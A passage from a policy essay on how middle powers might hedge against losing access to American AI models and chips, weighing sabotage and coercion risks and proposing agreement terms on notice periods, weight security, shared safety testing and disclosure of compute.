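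Their argument depends on the rival's fear of what the project might achieve, so it barely applies to a model weaker than the rival's own. Like a preventive strike on a nuclear plant, sabotage makes sense only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the attacker's loss from carrying it out. Suppose the attacker would lose 10 units by attacking, and the attack would halve the chance of success of a project otherwise certain to succeed. If the project's success would harm the attacker by 100 units, the attack prevents an expected loss of 50. If the project is a fallback for hospitals and its success would harm the attacker by 10 units, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 5, so it isn't worthwhile.

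Some middle-power sites could still become targets. A joint frontier project would be much closer to the kind of target Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind. A data centre such as Stargate UAE could be attacked because of OpenAI's work there, whatever its Emirati owner intended. A rival might also misjudge what a large cluster is for. Hacking is much cheaper than bombing, so a rival might think it worthwhile even against a less important target.

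The United States would have little need to sabotage an allied country's frontier project, because the project would depend on it for so much. Leicht thinks Washington could refuse to sell the chips or withdraw the American coding agents its engineers would need to start. It could also raise tariffs on unrelated goods or stop sharing intelligence, which would be especially dangerous for European countries worried about Russia. These measures are slower than a cyberattack but easier to justify in public. They could also stop a frontier project without affecting a reserve that already has its chips and models.

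### Terms that both sides might accept

The Galileo agreement worked because it protected the American interest in denying satellite navigation to enemies while accepting European independence. An AI agreement would similarly have to keep dangerous abilities from enemies while accepting middle powers' independence.

Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that guarantee access and state the conditions for suspending it. A supplier could promise six months' notice of ordinary policy changes, the same period as in the American agreement that lets Japan reprocess nuclear fuel. It could not promise this for a newly discovered danger, since attackers could exploit it during the notice period. For such emergencies, the agreement could allow immediate suspension for, say, two weeks, after which the supplier would have to restore access or give its reasons to allied experts.

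The supplier could also agree to apply any emergency suspension to its own citizens, which would make coercion much less attractive. In the example above, if cutting off an ally also meant cutting off American companies, the supplier's loss might rise from 20 to 60, and it would lose more than it gained from coercion even if the customer had no fallback. A government that feared real misuse could still suspend access, because Americans could misuse a dangerous model too. The United States would no longer be able to exclude only foreigners. Its allies would have to vet the users of the models with the fewest safeguards and accept that suspensions will sometimes happen.

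**Security for weights.** A country that holds powerful unpublished models would protect them to an agreed standard, which would limit who can copy them and have outside experts regularly try to break in. These protections would be pointless for weights that anyone can already download. The country would also delay publishing any model that gave attackers substantially new abilities. In return, the supplier would stop treating allied models as a threat in themselves and would sell the chips for them. This would be the hardest term for Europe to accept, because developers such as Mistral would lose some of the freedom to publish that attracts their users.

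**Shared testing.** Kerry wants the United States to review leading models with trusted partners through the existing network of safety institutes. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, which shows that this is practical. An agreement could exempt the institutes from any suspension of access, so that allies could check whether the danger was real. Woodward and Rogoyski would go further and preserve access for allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams responding to attacks. With shared testing, the supplier would no longer be the only government that knew its models' flaws, and the hedging state would have to submit its own models to the same tests.

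Levite and Dalton argue that states near the nuclear threshold should accept greater duties of transparency. An AI hedger could declare its large clusters and any training run above an agreed size, and state what its reserve is for. This would make it harder to mistake a hospital's fallback for a secret frontier project. The supplier would give up some of its discretion to refuse chips for declared and checked sites.

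A hedging government whose switching tests showed an f of 0.3 would have good reason to hide the result, because publishing it would show the supplier that a threat would work. But a government with an f of 0.8 would be glad to publish, so silence would also suggest weakness. Countries could avoid this problem by agreeing to declare chips and training runs but keep the test results secret.

| Term | What the supplier gives up | What the hedging state gives up |
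| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and equal treatment | Sudden cut-offs aimed only at foreigners | Unvetted use of the least guarded models |
| Security for weights | Its objection to allied models, and to selling chips for them | Immediate publication of models with dangerous new abilities |
| Shared testing | Sole knowledge of its models' flaws | Secrecy about its own models' flaws |
| Openness about capacity | Some discretion to refuse chips | Secrecy about large clusters and training runs |

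No court could force Washington or Beijing to keep such promises. A supplier would keep them mainly because it needed something in return, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory or the income from foreign customers. A fallback would also help, since it would give the customer time to use that leverage before its services fail.

Negotiations might also take too long. The EU and the United States took almost five years to agree on Galileo after the EU authorised talks, and the agreement entered into force on 12 December 2011, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*. Governments could start sooner with the terms that need no treaty, such as joint testing and a published promise of notice.
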